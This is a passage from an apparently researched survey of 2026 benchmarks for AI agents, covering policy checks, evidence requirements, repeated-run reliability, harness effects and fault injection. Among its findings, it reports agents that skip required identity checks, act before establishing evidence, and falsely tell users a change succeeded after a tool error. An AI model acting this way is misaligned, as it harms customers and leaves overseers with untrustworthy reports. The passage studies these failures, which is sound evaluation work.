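Some rarer violations matter more. Seven times, o4-mini changed an account without first doing a required identity check. The other two models never did this. All three scored similarly on the benchmark, between 37.5% and 41.4%, so a company would not have learned about this weakness from the scores alone.

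Other cases are debatable. Claude sometimes added up prices itself, even though the instructions required it to use the calculator. Sharma and colleagues ask whether this is a bug or a feature when the sum is correct. Instructions rarely distinguish mandatory rules from advice, so the grader can't tell them apart either.

### Weighing the violations

Cao and colleagues' gate treats all violations equally. An agent fails the run whether it misstates a baggage allowance or takes an extra $140 from a customer. They acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk.

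AgentPex weights its judges' scores, but the weights don't always reflect the harm a broken rule causes. It takes the weighted average and then caps the total at the lowest score from any "critical" judge, which always includes the judge of the agent's messages. In one run, Claude correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings but made four slightly subjective or overly polite remarks, such as telling the customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense". Those remarks lowered its message score to 85 out of 100, and its total was also 85. One mistake can also count twice if AgentPex extracts the same rule under two headings.

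In the same run, AgentPex flagged Claude for not fetching the reservations again after cancelling them. It based this on a predicted plan, a list of expected calls that a language model writes for each task. Such a plan is another reference sequence and has the same drawbacks. The judges that check explicit rules avoid these drawbacks.

A checker can also apply an explicit rule too literally. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a model that reviews an agent's write calls before they run. The reviewer blocked a flight change because the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" instead of just "yes". The agent passed this task in all four attempts without the reviewer, but in only one of four with it. Sharma and colleagues instruct their rule extractor to accept any equally clear confirmation.

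The number of corrupt successes a study finds depends heavily on which rules it checks. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) selects training examples using automatic checks that encode policy clauses. In τ²-bench's airline domain, only 1 of 152 successful runs in one batch and 10 of 189 in another broke an encoded clause. The paper's explanation is that a forbidden write call usually also leaves the database in the wrong state, so the benchmark has already failed the run.

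| Source | Rules it counts | Successful runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| *Policy-Verified Self-Training* | Policy clauses encoded as automatic checks | 1% and 5% |
| Rabinovich and colleagues | Lookups required before write calls | 8% to 17% |
| Cao and colleagues | Six tests of actions and messages | 27% to 78% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Rules extracted from the instructions, and predicted plans | 83% |

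The studies used different models and versions of the tasks, so the rules alone don't explain these differences. A weaker model, Gemma-4-26B, broke an encoded clause in 17 of 98 passing runs. Still, the pattern suggests a good final-state check already catches most forbidden changes. The violations it misses are mainly skipped lookups, false statements and breaches of protocol.

A single percentage for "corrupt success" is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the rules checked. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated industries, cites the legal or company requirement for each check, so readers can decide how much a violation matters. It also cautions that failing a check doesn't prove the agent broke the law.

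### Evidence before action

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeActBench, a benchmark that specifies the facts an agent must establish before a *consequential action*, meaning a write call or any other call with an outside effect. It avoids both vague rules and model judges.

In the paper's main example, a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge, C2. Before issuing it, the agent has to establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it is eligible for a refund and what the amount is. An *evidence ledger* tracks each fact, the call that produced it and the record it describes. Reading that charge C1 was $49.99 doesn't establish the amount of C2, even if the two amounts are the same.

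The ledger also tracks results that later actions need. If a notice to the customer must include the refund number, the agent has to wait until the refund has gone through and then use the number it returned, such as R42. The agent can otherwise collect facts by any valid route and perform independent actions in any order.

The 656 cases come from six fields, including customer service, finance and healthcare. Lin and colleagues tested five models, each with two *harnesses* (software that runs the loop of calls and results). This table shows the lowest and highest success rates among the ten combinations.

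| Type of case | Cases | What success requires | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a proposed action | 86 | Allow, block or defer it correctly | 78–98% |
| No action justified | 175 | Investigate fully, then stop for the right reason | 34–73% |
| One action | 131 | Establish every fact, then act correctly | 31–61% |
| Chain of actions | 132 | Also pass each result on correctly | 12–65% |
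| Branching actions | 132 | Also respect the dependencies between branches | 34–66% |

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the highest overall score, 67.2%, and GLM-5.2 in ZCode had the lowest, 37.7%. Agents were much better at judging a proposed action than at doing the work themselves.

Most problems occurred before the action. In the cases where no action was justified, agents stopped before finishing the investigation 22% to 63% of the time. In the cases with one action, agents tried to act before they had all the evidence in 37% to 67% of the runs that included an attempt. When agents collected the evidence first, they completed the task 93% to 100% of the time in nine of the ten combinations, and 83% of the time in the other.

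These figures don't measure harm, because an agent that stops too early has changed nothing and one that acts too early may still do the right thing. In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues gave agents a proposed action and had them find the evidence and decide whether to allow the action. They scored only the decision, and the agents were right 73% to 95% of the time in the eight combinations with enough data. Having the proposed action made the task easier, but the result also suggests that agents can often make the right decision without establishing every required fact.

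The agents had more trouble holding back when evidence was missing. Lin and colleagues made a decisive record unavailable in 43 of the one-action cases, and the three agents in this experiment still acted about half the time. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had called the tool that should have supplied the record, but they may have acted without noticing that it was missing. Explicitly warning them that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe had no clear effect.

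Surprisingly, the agents acted less often when the person making the request claimed to have already checked the missing record. DeepSeek went from acting in 23 cases to 6, GLM from 20 to 10, and Qwen from 23 to 6. The claim may have drawn attention to the gap, but Lin and colleagues measured only behaviour, so they can't say why this happened.

The grader seems accurate. Reviewers examined 300 of its verdicts on whether the evidence supported an action, half of them positive and half negative. They disagreed with three of the positive verdicts and two of the negative ones. In another test, the grader rejected four valid alternative routes because it mishandled dates. After a fix, it accepted all the valid alternatives and rejected all 50 runs with outdated evidence or evidence about the wrong record.

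However, its definition of success is strict. In one case, a customer asked for a backdated refund but the proof of cancellation was unavailable. Claude investigated fully and issued no refund, but it reported its decision as "block" instead of "defer", so it failed. A company would probably care much more about whether Claude issued the refund than about which label it reported.

Even a strict grader can miss a violation if it lacks the relevant facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a "Team Reference Sheet" that looks like an ordinary shared document. The personnel department has put it in the folder temporarily, and only personnel staff and managers may see it. This restriction does not appear in the tool results, so an agent could share the file with an unauthorized colleague and the trace would show no sign of a problem. To catch the violation, the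 grader would need separate information about who may see the file.

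## Repeated runs of the same task

Each of the checks so far evaluates one run. To find out how often an agent succeeds, evaluators run it on the same task many times from the same starting point and count the passes.

### Calculating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent passes c of its n runs on a task. The estimate of pass@1 is simply c/n. For larger values of k, the evaluator can consider every possible set of k runs from the n. There are C(n, k) of these sets, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of these, C(c, k) contain only passes and C(n − c, k) contain only failures. All the others contain at least one of each. This gives two formulas:

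pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent passes 15 of 20 runs, there are 4,845 possible sets of four runs, and 1,365 of them contain only passes. Pass^4, the estimated chance that four runs all pass, is therefore 1365/4845, or about 28%. Five sets contain only failures, so pass@4, the estimated chance that at least one of four runs passes, is 1 − 5/4845, or about 99.9%.

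A simpler estimate of pass^k is (c/n)^k, which gives 32% here. It tends to be too high because it is the chance of drawing four passes when the same run can be drawn more than once. If the runs are independent, the formula with C(c, k) is *unbiased*, meaning its estimates are right on average.

A benchmark makes these calculations for each task and then averages the results over all tasks. Two agents with the same average success rate can get very different results. For example, on a benchmark with two tasks, agent A might always solve one and never solve the other, while agent B has a 50% chance of solving each.

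| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@4 | 50% | 94% |
| Pass^4 | 50% | 6% |

A company could give agent A the task it always solves and leave the other task to its staff. With agent B, someone would have to check every result. Retries would help agent B only if the company could recognise a failed attempt and undo its effects, and the agent might already have cancelled a customer's booking by then.

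### Twenty runs in ThinkingBox

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on the 507 tasks in ThinkingBox, the Microsoft benchmark that includes the quiet-room task. Each model attempted every task 20 times, for 10,140 runs per model. The tasks come from five invented businesses: an electronics shop (98 tasks), a hotel-booking company (104), a car insurer (100), and the internal support desks of a bank (104) and a consulting firm (101).

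One run mustn't affect the next. If an agent cancelled the wrong booking in its first run and the booking stayed cancelled, the second run would be a different task. Microsoft prevents this by starting new copies of the tool servers for each run and loading the same initial records. Many runs can therefore take place at once without sharing any records. When the conversation ends, the software calls a tool on each server, hidden from the agent, to collect the effects of the run. It then runs the checks and shuts the servers down.

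A run passes only if it passes every check. Every task has a check that compares the final database with a single correct state, so a missing, wrong or extra change fails the run. In 30 tasks, a model judge also checks something about the reply, such as whether the agent kept a hotel's confidential classification to itself. The other 477 tasks have no check on what the agent tells the user. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could make the right change, describe it wrongly and still pass, so their scores can include corrupt successes.

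Like the agent, the simulated user varies between runs. It words its replies differently each time and sometimes invents a fact. Two models examined 19,390 of its replies and flagged 6.3% as containing an unsupported or contradictory claim. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of these flags, so the true rate may be closer to 3%.

Technical faults matter too, because Li and colleagues count them as failed runs. The sample of 9,157 conversations that supplied those replies included 63 technical errors, or 0.7%. If errors occurred at random at that rate, even a perfect agent would pass all 20 runs on only 87% of tasks. OpenEnv's *ThinkingBox*, an adapter that lets other software run the benchmark, reports technical faults separately. The problem also affects coding benchmarks, where the configuration of the computers alone can change scores by more than the gap between leading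 models, according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026).

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The table shows the results for six of the 18 models.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@20 | Pass^20 | Tasks never passed | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 106 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 45 | 128 |
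| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 67 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 147 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 31 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% | 54 | 38 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are a real example of two agents like A and B. Their average success rates are within one percentage point of each other, but Astra got the same result in all 20 runs on 75% of the tasks, compared with 20% for Kimi. Qwen3.8-27B solved nearly 90% of the 507 tasks at least once but solved only 38 of them every time.

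The pass^20 column is less reliable than the counts beside it. Li and colleagues say they use the simpler estimate, (c/n)^20, because the unbiased one gives zero to any task with even one failure in 20 runs. Under the simpler estimate, a task that an agent passed 19 times out of 20 still scores 36%. In August, Microsoft reported a pass^20 of 25.25% for GPT-5.4, the share of tasks it passed all 20 times. The revised paper gives 30.6%, although the number of tasks passed all 20 times is still 128.

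Claude Opus 5's score of 47.53% is 241 out of 507, so it seems to come from the stricter calculation. If so, its lead over the other models is larger than it appears in the column.

Passing all 20 runs doesn't prove that an agent is perfectly reliable. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would still have a 12% chance of passing all 20.

The best model for a company may depend on whether it cares about average success or consistency. GPT-5.6-sol had the lowest estimated cost per successful run, about 13 cents, while GPT-6 Astra cost 29 cents. But when Li and colleagues divided each model's total cost by the number of tasks it passed in every run, Astra cost $7.45 per task and GPT-5.6-sol cost $9.76. GPT-5.4 was cheapest by that measure, at $6.80.

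### Why GPT-6 Astra scored below GPT-5.4

GPT-6 Astra is the newer model, but its pass@1 was seven points lower than GPT-5.4's. Li and colleagues don't explain why.

The deficit comes entirely from tasks that Astra never passed. On the tasks that each model passed at least once, Astra succeeded in 82% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 72%. Astra failed every run of at least 102 tasks that GPT-5.4 passed at least once. Astra was furthest behind in car insurance (16 points) and hotel bookings (12 points), and slightly ahead in the consulting firm's tasks.

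Astra seems unlikely to have a general problem running in this software. It solved 94.8% of a set of short programming tasks there, compared with 93.9% for GPT-5.4. It also doesn't seem to have given up early on the business tasks, since it made about as many write calls per run as GPT-5.4.

An agent that fails a task 20 times out of 20 is probably making the same decision each time, perhaps because it interprets a company rule differently from the task's author. Some of these failures could be acceptable outcomes marked as failures, because only one final state counts as a pass for each task. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by checking every task by hand and removing those with more than one defensible outcome. They also note that the simulated user, GPT-5.4-mini, comes from the same model family as one of the agents, and they can't rule out that this affected the conversations.

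The question remains open, and the next step would be to read Astra's traces on the 102 or more tasks that only GPT-5.4 passed. The same analysis might be useful for Claude Opus 5, which led the benchmark but failed 106 tasks in every run.

### Are the failure labels useful?

Li and colleagues give each failed run one of four labels. They use fixed rules to check the trace for evidence of each label, in the order shown here, and assign the first one that applies. The shares are averages over 14 models.

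| Label | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | 79.9% | A bank employee with read-only access asks for write access. The tool returns an error because he already has access, but the agent tells him it has made the change. |
| No state-changing action | 2.9% | A customer asks about a ticket for a missing parcel. The agent reports its status but doesn't put it on hold, as the policy requires. |
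| Incomplete user resolution | 7.0% | The agent marks a ticket for a delayed order as solved and ends the conversation with "In the meantime?" |
| Wrong state update | 10.3% | A driver has already had two payment extensions in a year, the most the policy allows, and the agent grants a third. |

The label "tool usage" applies to any tool error, failed precondition or unsuccessful lookup from which the agent doesn't recover, not only to malformed calls. In the bank example, the call was well formed, but the agent should have removed the old access before granting the new one, recorded the change in a ticket, and not claimed success. The label doesn't help a developer choose whether to rewrite the error message, explain the procedure in the agent's instructions or make the agent check the records before it replies.

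The order of the rules also makes the tool-usage failure category larger, because a run with both an unrecovered error and a wrong update counts only as a tool-usage failure. In a separate analysis of 79,853 failed runs from 12 models, 77.6% left a wrong value in the records and 43.3% left an extra change. Both figures are far higher than the 10.3% of failures labelled as wrong updates.

In 67.2% of the failed runs in that analysis, the agent made a write call, ended the conversation normally and got no explicit error in its last tool result. The labels cover a somewhat different group of models, but if the failures are similar, at least 47% of failures would be labeled "tool usage" even though the last tool result contained no explicit error.

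Errors are also common in good runs. In one passing run, a customer asks to join the shop's membership scheme, and a lookup returns an error because the customer isn't a member yet, which is what the agent needed to find out. The results therefore depend on how the rules determine whether an agent has recovered, which is hard to judge from an error message alone.

The label is too broad to diagnose much, especially for the best models. It covers 97% of GPT-6 Astra's failures and 96% of Claude Opus 5's, so their developers can hardly use it to decide what to fix, though it can still help them find where to start reading a trace. Microsoft recommends that agents change their plan after a failed action and verify the records before reporting success. That would probably have helped in the bank example, but the labels don't show how many other failures it would prevent.

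### Training on the verdicts

Li and colleagues also used the checks as a reward in reinforcement learning. An attempt scores 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at the same task and learns from the differences between their scores. If all eight pass or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from.

The researchers therefore used repeated runs to choose the practice tasks. They ran the untrained model on a larger collection, estimated its chance of solving each task, and removed the tasks it almost always or almost never solved. For their main experiment, they kept 187 tasks with estimated success rates between about 8% and 90%. None of the practice tasks were among the benchmark's 507 tasks.

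| Model | Pass@1 before training | Pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.7% | 13.3% |

After training, Qwen3.8-27B scored higher than GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, although Kimi-K3 is about 100 times its size. Qwen3.8-27B's largest gain was on the bank's tasks, from 47.9% to 62.4%. The smallest model gained 7.7 points overall, slightly less than Qwen3.8-27B, but still passed only 4.7% of its runs on the insurance tasks.

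These results suggest that the checks are accurate enough to train on. However, Li and colleagues report only pass@1 for the trained models, so the improvement could come from solving new tasks occasionally or from solving familiar tasks more consistently. The difference would matter a lot to a company.

### The program around the model

ThinkingBox runs every model in the same harness. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) varies both the model and the harness to find out how much the harness matters. The first version, from November, covered 12 models, five harnesses and 53,100 runs, and the December revision covers 19 models and 84,600 runs. The OpenClaw Foundation, which led the study, makes one of the harnesses, but that harness ranked in the middle of the five.

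The 100 tasks are everyday errands based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. The agent typically has to search through almost 200 files, some outdated or contradictory. Each combination of model and harness gets three attempts at every task, at each of three levels of reasoning effort. For most tasks, a model judge grades each run against a list of criteria, and the run passes only if it meets all of them.

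On average, a single attempt passed 42.9% of the time. At least one of three attempts passed in 59.9% of cases, and all three passed in 26.5%. For GPT-6 Astra, the corresponding figures were 62.5%, 75.1% and 48.8%. The last two figures describe the same sets of three attempts, and Astra didn't get worse with repetition. Rubio-Licht (2026) misread them in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, writing that Astra's accuracy was 75% in one test and dropped to 49% when the test was repeated.

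Koc (2026) points out in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that some of the inconsistency may come from the judge, because it graded each run only once. When people checked a sample of its decisions on individual criteria, they confirmed 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails. One false fail is enough to make a set of three good attempts look inconsistent, so the agents may be more consistent than their scores suggest.

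The criteria are also strict. In one task, the user wants a restaurant recommendation and the names of the files that support it. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 runs, but only 220 runs passed, and 518 failed solely because they didn't name all the necessary files. The user did ask for the files, so failing these runs was correct, but many people would still have been happy with the recommendation alone.

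This table shows the single-attempt pass rates of the five best models in each harness. The last column is the share of tasks on which all three attempts passed, averaged over the harnesses.

| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex | All three passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 64.7% | 48.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 60.0% | 47.0% |
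| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 53.2% | 63.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.6% | 60.6% | 59.6% | 56.6% | 56.8% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.1% | 63.7% | 44.8% |

The pass rates published by Koc and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation is due to the harness, which they don't calculate themselves. Across the 18 models that ran in all five harnesses, about 94% of the variance comes from differences between models. Less than 1% comes from some harnesses being better overall. The remaining 5% to 6% comes from some models doing better or worse in particular harnesses, and from chance.

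For the five best models, however, the model accounts for only about 19% of the variance by the same calculation and the harness for about 40%, with the rest due to model-harness combinations and chance. Much of this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. The four models from OpenAI and Google all got their lowest scores in it, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got its second-highest.

Choosing five models with similar scores makes the differences between models look small, so this isn't a general rule about strong models. But people choosing an agent often compare only the best few, and for them the harness may matter as much as the model.

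The harness can also greatly affect cost. GPT-6 Astra cost an estimated $0.60 per attempt in Pi and $1.94 in OpenClaw, where its pass rate was slightly lower. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found a similar pattern with two models and three harnesses on 50 programming tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's pass rate by at most 8 points but changed the amount of text the model processed per solved task by a factor of up to 40. Golev recommends publishing the full details of the harness, the running time and the amount of text processed with any model comparison.

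## Changing the tools or the surroundings on purpose

*ShellBench* ran the same models on the same tasks in different harnesses, so a consistent difference in results between two harnesses had to come from the harnesses. Evaluators can run the same kind of controlled experiment on the tools, the user's request or the people the agent works with. They run a task normally, then change one thing and run it again. If the agent succeeds less often, the change is probably the cause.

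In the quiet-room task, an evaluator could make the booking tool time out the first time the agent calls it. Suppose an agent passes 18 of 20 runs with a working tool and 8 of 20 with the timeout. The agent has trouble with timeouts. The same final-state check grades all 40 runs, so the evaluator doesn't have to write a reference sequence.

Evaluators need undisturbed runs to measure the effect of a change. *DynamicMCPBench* puts distractor tools in every task, which doesn't by itself show how much the distractors matter. Evaluators also need to know how much the undisturbed runs vary. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard and checked whether each run ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs of a task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so an evaluator who expected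 100% would have blamed the faults for differences that occur without them.

### Disturbing one call at four points

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) applies this method to single tool calls. Its 40 small tools always return the same result for the same arguments, and the main experiment used 16 of them to test seven models. Each disturbed task is a copy of a normal one with a light, medium or heavy change.

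In one task, a user asks for the metro route from a hotel to an expo, not just the travel time. The correct call is `calculate_route` with the origin `hotel`, the target `expo` and the profile `metro`. It returns a 9 km route that takes 22 minutes. Another tool, `estimate_travel_time`, takes the same three arguments.

The examples in this table apply the four kinds of disturbance to the metro request. The success rates are averages over all tasks, models and severity levels.

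| What changes | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 97.9% |
| Tool interface | Both travel tools get vague, similar names | 91.8% |
| User's request | The user mentions a taxi before settling on the metro | 77.3% |
| Runtime | The tool times out after returning part of the route | 68.8% |
| Tool output | The result lacks the distance, or includes a competing route | 45.5% |

To find where a failure began, a program checks, in a fixed order, whether the model made a call, used a valid format, chose the right tool, supplied the required arguments with the right values, and handled the result correctly. The program then checks whether an earlier error could have caused the one it found.

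Suppose the vague names lead the agent to choose `estimate_travel_time`. The agent passes the correct arguments, the tool runs without an error, and the agent reports a journey of 22 minutes. The user doesn't know the way, and the program attributes the failure to the choice of tool. If the wrong tool had needed different arguments, the arguments would have been wrong too, but the program would still attribute the failure to the tool choice.

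If the result includes a competing route and the agent reports that route, the agent has mishandled the output. After a timeout, the agent has to judge whether the call succeeded, whether to retry it, what kind of failure occurred and which part of the result to keep. If it gets any of these wrong, the run fails.

The labels aren't independent of the experiment, because the program uses a list of expected errors for each kind of disturbance to decide how far to trace an error back. When the interface was disturbed, the program labelled 89.1% of the failures as wrong choices of tool, but this is partly what we would expect from its rules.

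Attempts to repair the failures are better evidence. When Zheng and colleagues put clear names beside the disguised ones, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 21 to 30 out of 30, which is unsurprising because the clear names largely undo the disturbance. A failed repair is more informative. In tasks with disturbed requests, many failures looked like errors in the arguments, but the program had traced them to the choice of tool. Telling the model to reason carefully about the arguments left its score at 21 out of 30, as expected if the program's labels were correct.

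Disturbed outputs caused the most failures, but some of those tasks may have been impossible. The models succeeded only 14.2% of the time on the hardest kind, which removes information from the result. A human reviewer judged that at least part of the answer could be recovered from the remaining information in all 20 light cases, 14 of 20 medium cases and 7 of 20 heavy ones. Only one of the 48 heavy tasks had a successful run by any model.

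A sensible agent would repeat the call or tell the user that the distance was missing. In this test, the agent gets only one call before it must make a decision, and only the original answer counts as correct. The format of that decision may also cause failures. Without disturbances, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed only 75.0% of the output tasks, compared with at least 97.9% of the tasks in each of the other three groups, so the disturbances alone can't explain its score of 31.9% with disturbed outputs.

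### Two disturbances at once

Real faults can coincide, so Zheng and colleagues also tested five pairs of disturbances. They compared the success rate under each pair with the rate under the more damaging disturbance alone. On average, the success rate was lower under the pair, and they conclude that combinations often create problems that the separate tests don't predict.

Two disturbances would usually do more harm than one even if they were unrelated. A better comparison is with the result expected if the losses added up, or if each disturbance had its usual effect regardless of the other. The published averages allow a rough estimate of both, the second by multiplying the two success rates.

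| | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| More damaging disturbance alone | 62.1% | 29.2% |
| Other disturbance alone | 88.7% | 72.2% |
| Expected if the losses add up | 53% | 4% |
| Expected if the effects are independent | 55% | 21% |
| Actual result with both | 44.8% | 20.0% |

At medium severity, the combination is worse than either estimate, so the disturbances seem to reinforce each other. Both of the worst pairs included competing results, one with confusingly similar tools and the other with a contradictory request. An agent that is unsure what the user wants will probably also struggle to tell which of two results is right.

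At heavy severity, the result is close to the estimate for independent effects. The combined loss is smaller than the sum of the separate losses because each disturbance alone causes so many failures, and a run that would fail under more than one disturbance still counts as one failure.

Some pairs scored up to 11 points higher than their more damaging member did alone. Zheng and colleagues don't treat this as an improvement, because very low scores leave little room to fall and an explicit error can make a confusing task clearer. Each model attempted only 16 tasks for each pair and severity. The researchers also left out pairs on which nearly every run failed, so the five pairs aren't representative of all combinations.

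### Is the problem noticing the fault?

When a tool is faulty, an agent has to notice the fault, diagnose it and find another way to finish the task. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, argue that agents mostly fail at diagnosis and can often recover once they know what the fault is.

Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks, most of which need four tools. Each task has one of five kinds of fault:

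- The tool's documentation no longer matches how it works.
- Part of the agent's request gets lost or altered before it reaches the tool.
- The tool times out or crashes.
- The result arrives in an unexpected format.
- Several sources give conflicting or incomplete information.

Every task still has at least one route to the correct answer. The best of 12 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%.

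To find out why agents failed, the researchers ran five models on 200 of the tasks under four conditions.

| Condition | What happens | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | The agent gets faulty tools and no help | – |
| Extra compute | After a failure, the agent gets ten more rounds but no hint | +3.5 to +11.5 points |
| Hint | After a failure, the agent gets information about the fault | +25.5 to +35.5 points |
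| Fault-free run | The agent gets working tools | about +35 to +50 points |

GPT-5.4 mini, for example, reached 84.0% with hints and 52.0% with extra compute. The extra-compute condition is a good control because without it, the benefit of a hint might come just from having a second attempt. Tian and colleagues conclude that agents can often recover when they know what is wrong, so diagnosis must be the bottleneck.

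After the first failed tool response, agents retried the same tool in 44% to 76% of runs, depending on the model, and stopped immediately in fewer than 12%. Retrying was common in the best model and in much weaker ones. Tian and colleagues infer that success depends on whether the agent's reaction fits the fault. A retry makes sense after a timeout but won't help if the tool now expects a differently named argument. However, the agents were instructed to retry a failed tool or use another one, so these figures don't show what they would have done without that instruction.

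The published prompts also reveal two problems with the main comparison. Agents without hints had to follow the rule "allow at most one unguided retry per failed tool". The rule seems to apply to the extra-compute runs too, since those agents also had no hints. If so, some of their ten additional rounds were of little use, and agents with hints may have done better partly because they could retry more often.

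The hints may also contain more than a diagnosis. The prompt for filling in a tool's arguments includes required fields taken from the hint and an instruction to convert values if the hint calls for it. An agent that is given the field to fill in and the format to use has part of the solution. The prompts also allow for a plain label that names the kind of fault without explaining how to recover from it. Runs with only that label would test the claim much better, but Tian and colleagues don't report any.

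In the experiment, most of the failed tasks were solvable, and information about the fault helped the agents much more than extra time did. The results don't show whether the agents had failed to identify the fault or had identified it but didn't know how to respond.

Kraishan measured these abilities separately, with six models and one fault per run. A model judge decided whether the agent had treated the tool's result as a problem. Agents did so 91.3% of the time when the tool returned an explicit error, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of the runs without an injected fault, partly because the tools sometimes produce real errors. Asking the agents to check every result made no clear difference.

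Agents miss many silent faults, but in this experiment noticing a fault had little connection with recovering from it. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than the ordinary versions of the same models and changed their plan 10.4 points more often, but the two groups recovered about equally often. Only a missing tool, which produces an explicit error, clearly reduced the recovery rate, to 39.9%. Silent wrong values had no clear effect on the final state.

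The faults in Kraishan's tests were mild, which may explain this. Each one occurred once, later calls worked normally, and a wrong value in a result didn't alter the stored records. The recovery measure also compares only the records, so an agent could tell a customer the wrong account balance and still count as having recovered.

It can also be unclear what an agent should have noticed. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) made a flight-booking tool report success while leaving the reservation unchanged. An agent that then tells the customer the flight has been changed may have overlooked the unchanged reservation, or may not have checked the reservation yet. Across several kinds of fault, they found 44 runs in which the agent relied on false information and saw evidence against it at some point. Only 17 of those agents saw the evidence before they first used the information. The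 other 27 could have looked for evidence sooner, but they didn't ignore any.

### The cost of using a tool

Evaluators can also remove the tools. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) added distracting sentences to school mathematics problems and compared models with and without a calculator. In one problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total, which is 72.

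The researchers changed one part of the setup at a time, going from no tools to a working calculator. The table shows the share of problems each model solved.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools, step-by-step reasoning | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| No tools, but a prompt in the tool-calling style | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| A dummy calculator that returns nothing useful | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
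| A working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

The differences between the rows add up to the whole gap. For GPT-4.1 mini, the new prompt style lowered the score by 4.0 points, the process of calling a tool lowered it by 37.9, and a working calculator raised it by 27.8. Overall, having a calculator lowered the score by 14.1 points. Zhang and colleagues call the loss from the calling process a "tool-use tax".

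The drop in accuracy with the calculator was slightly larger on the original problems than on those with distracting information. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, solved 93.2% of the original problems without tools and 75.4% with the calculator, a difference of 17.8 points. So their results don't support presenting this as a problem that appears when the input contains distracting information.

The instructions may explain much of the gap. Without tools, the model was told to work through the problem step by step before answering. With the calculator, it was told not to do arithmetic itself and to give only a brief explanation at the end. So the two conditions differ in how much reasoning the model could do, as well as in whether it had a tool.

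This particularly affects the dummy calculator. If those runs used the same instructions, as the design implies, the model wasn't allowed to calculate for itself and got no help from the tool. Some of the 37.9 points may come from this combination, and the 27.8 points gained with a working calculator would then largely be a recovery from it. The total gap of 14.1 points is the same however the researchers divide it, but it still reflects the different instructions.

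In another condition, the calculator returned the correct final answer whatever calculation the model sent. GPT-4.1 mini still solved only 82.2% of the problems. Zhang and colleagues take the remaining errors as a sign that models have trouble using tool results. But a model that sent half of 48 and got back 72, the final answer, might reasonably treat 72 as an intermediate result, add April's 48 clips and answer 120.

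The evidence that the calculator was mostly unnecessary is more convincing. Of the 780 problems that GPT-4.1 mini solved with the working calculator but not with the dummy one, it solved 95.4% without any tools. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, the models had tools that could search the text, and using them lowered scores by only 0.6 to 2.5 points.

The tax therefore depends on whether the model needs the tool. In the quiet-room task it does, because it can't change a booking by reasoning alone. But agents also have to recognise when a tool is unnecessary, and *ToolFailBench* (2026) includes 250 control tasks that require none.

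### Moving knowledge and authority

In most benchmarks the agent can use all the tools directly, but in a company it might have to ask one colleague to find an order and another to cancel it. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) tests what happens when other participants hold the tools.

The experiment ran 18 shop tasks from τ-bench in three settings. In the first, the agent has all 15 tools. In the second, one participant, Vega, holds the tools, and the agent has to message Vega to use them. In the third, six participants each do one kind of work, and the agent doesn't know who does what. For example, Dorian can look up orders, but only Fenn can cancel them. If the agent asks Dorian to cancel an order, Dorian declines without mentioning Fenn.

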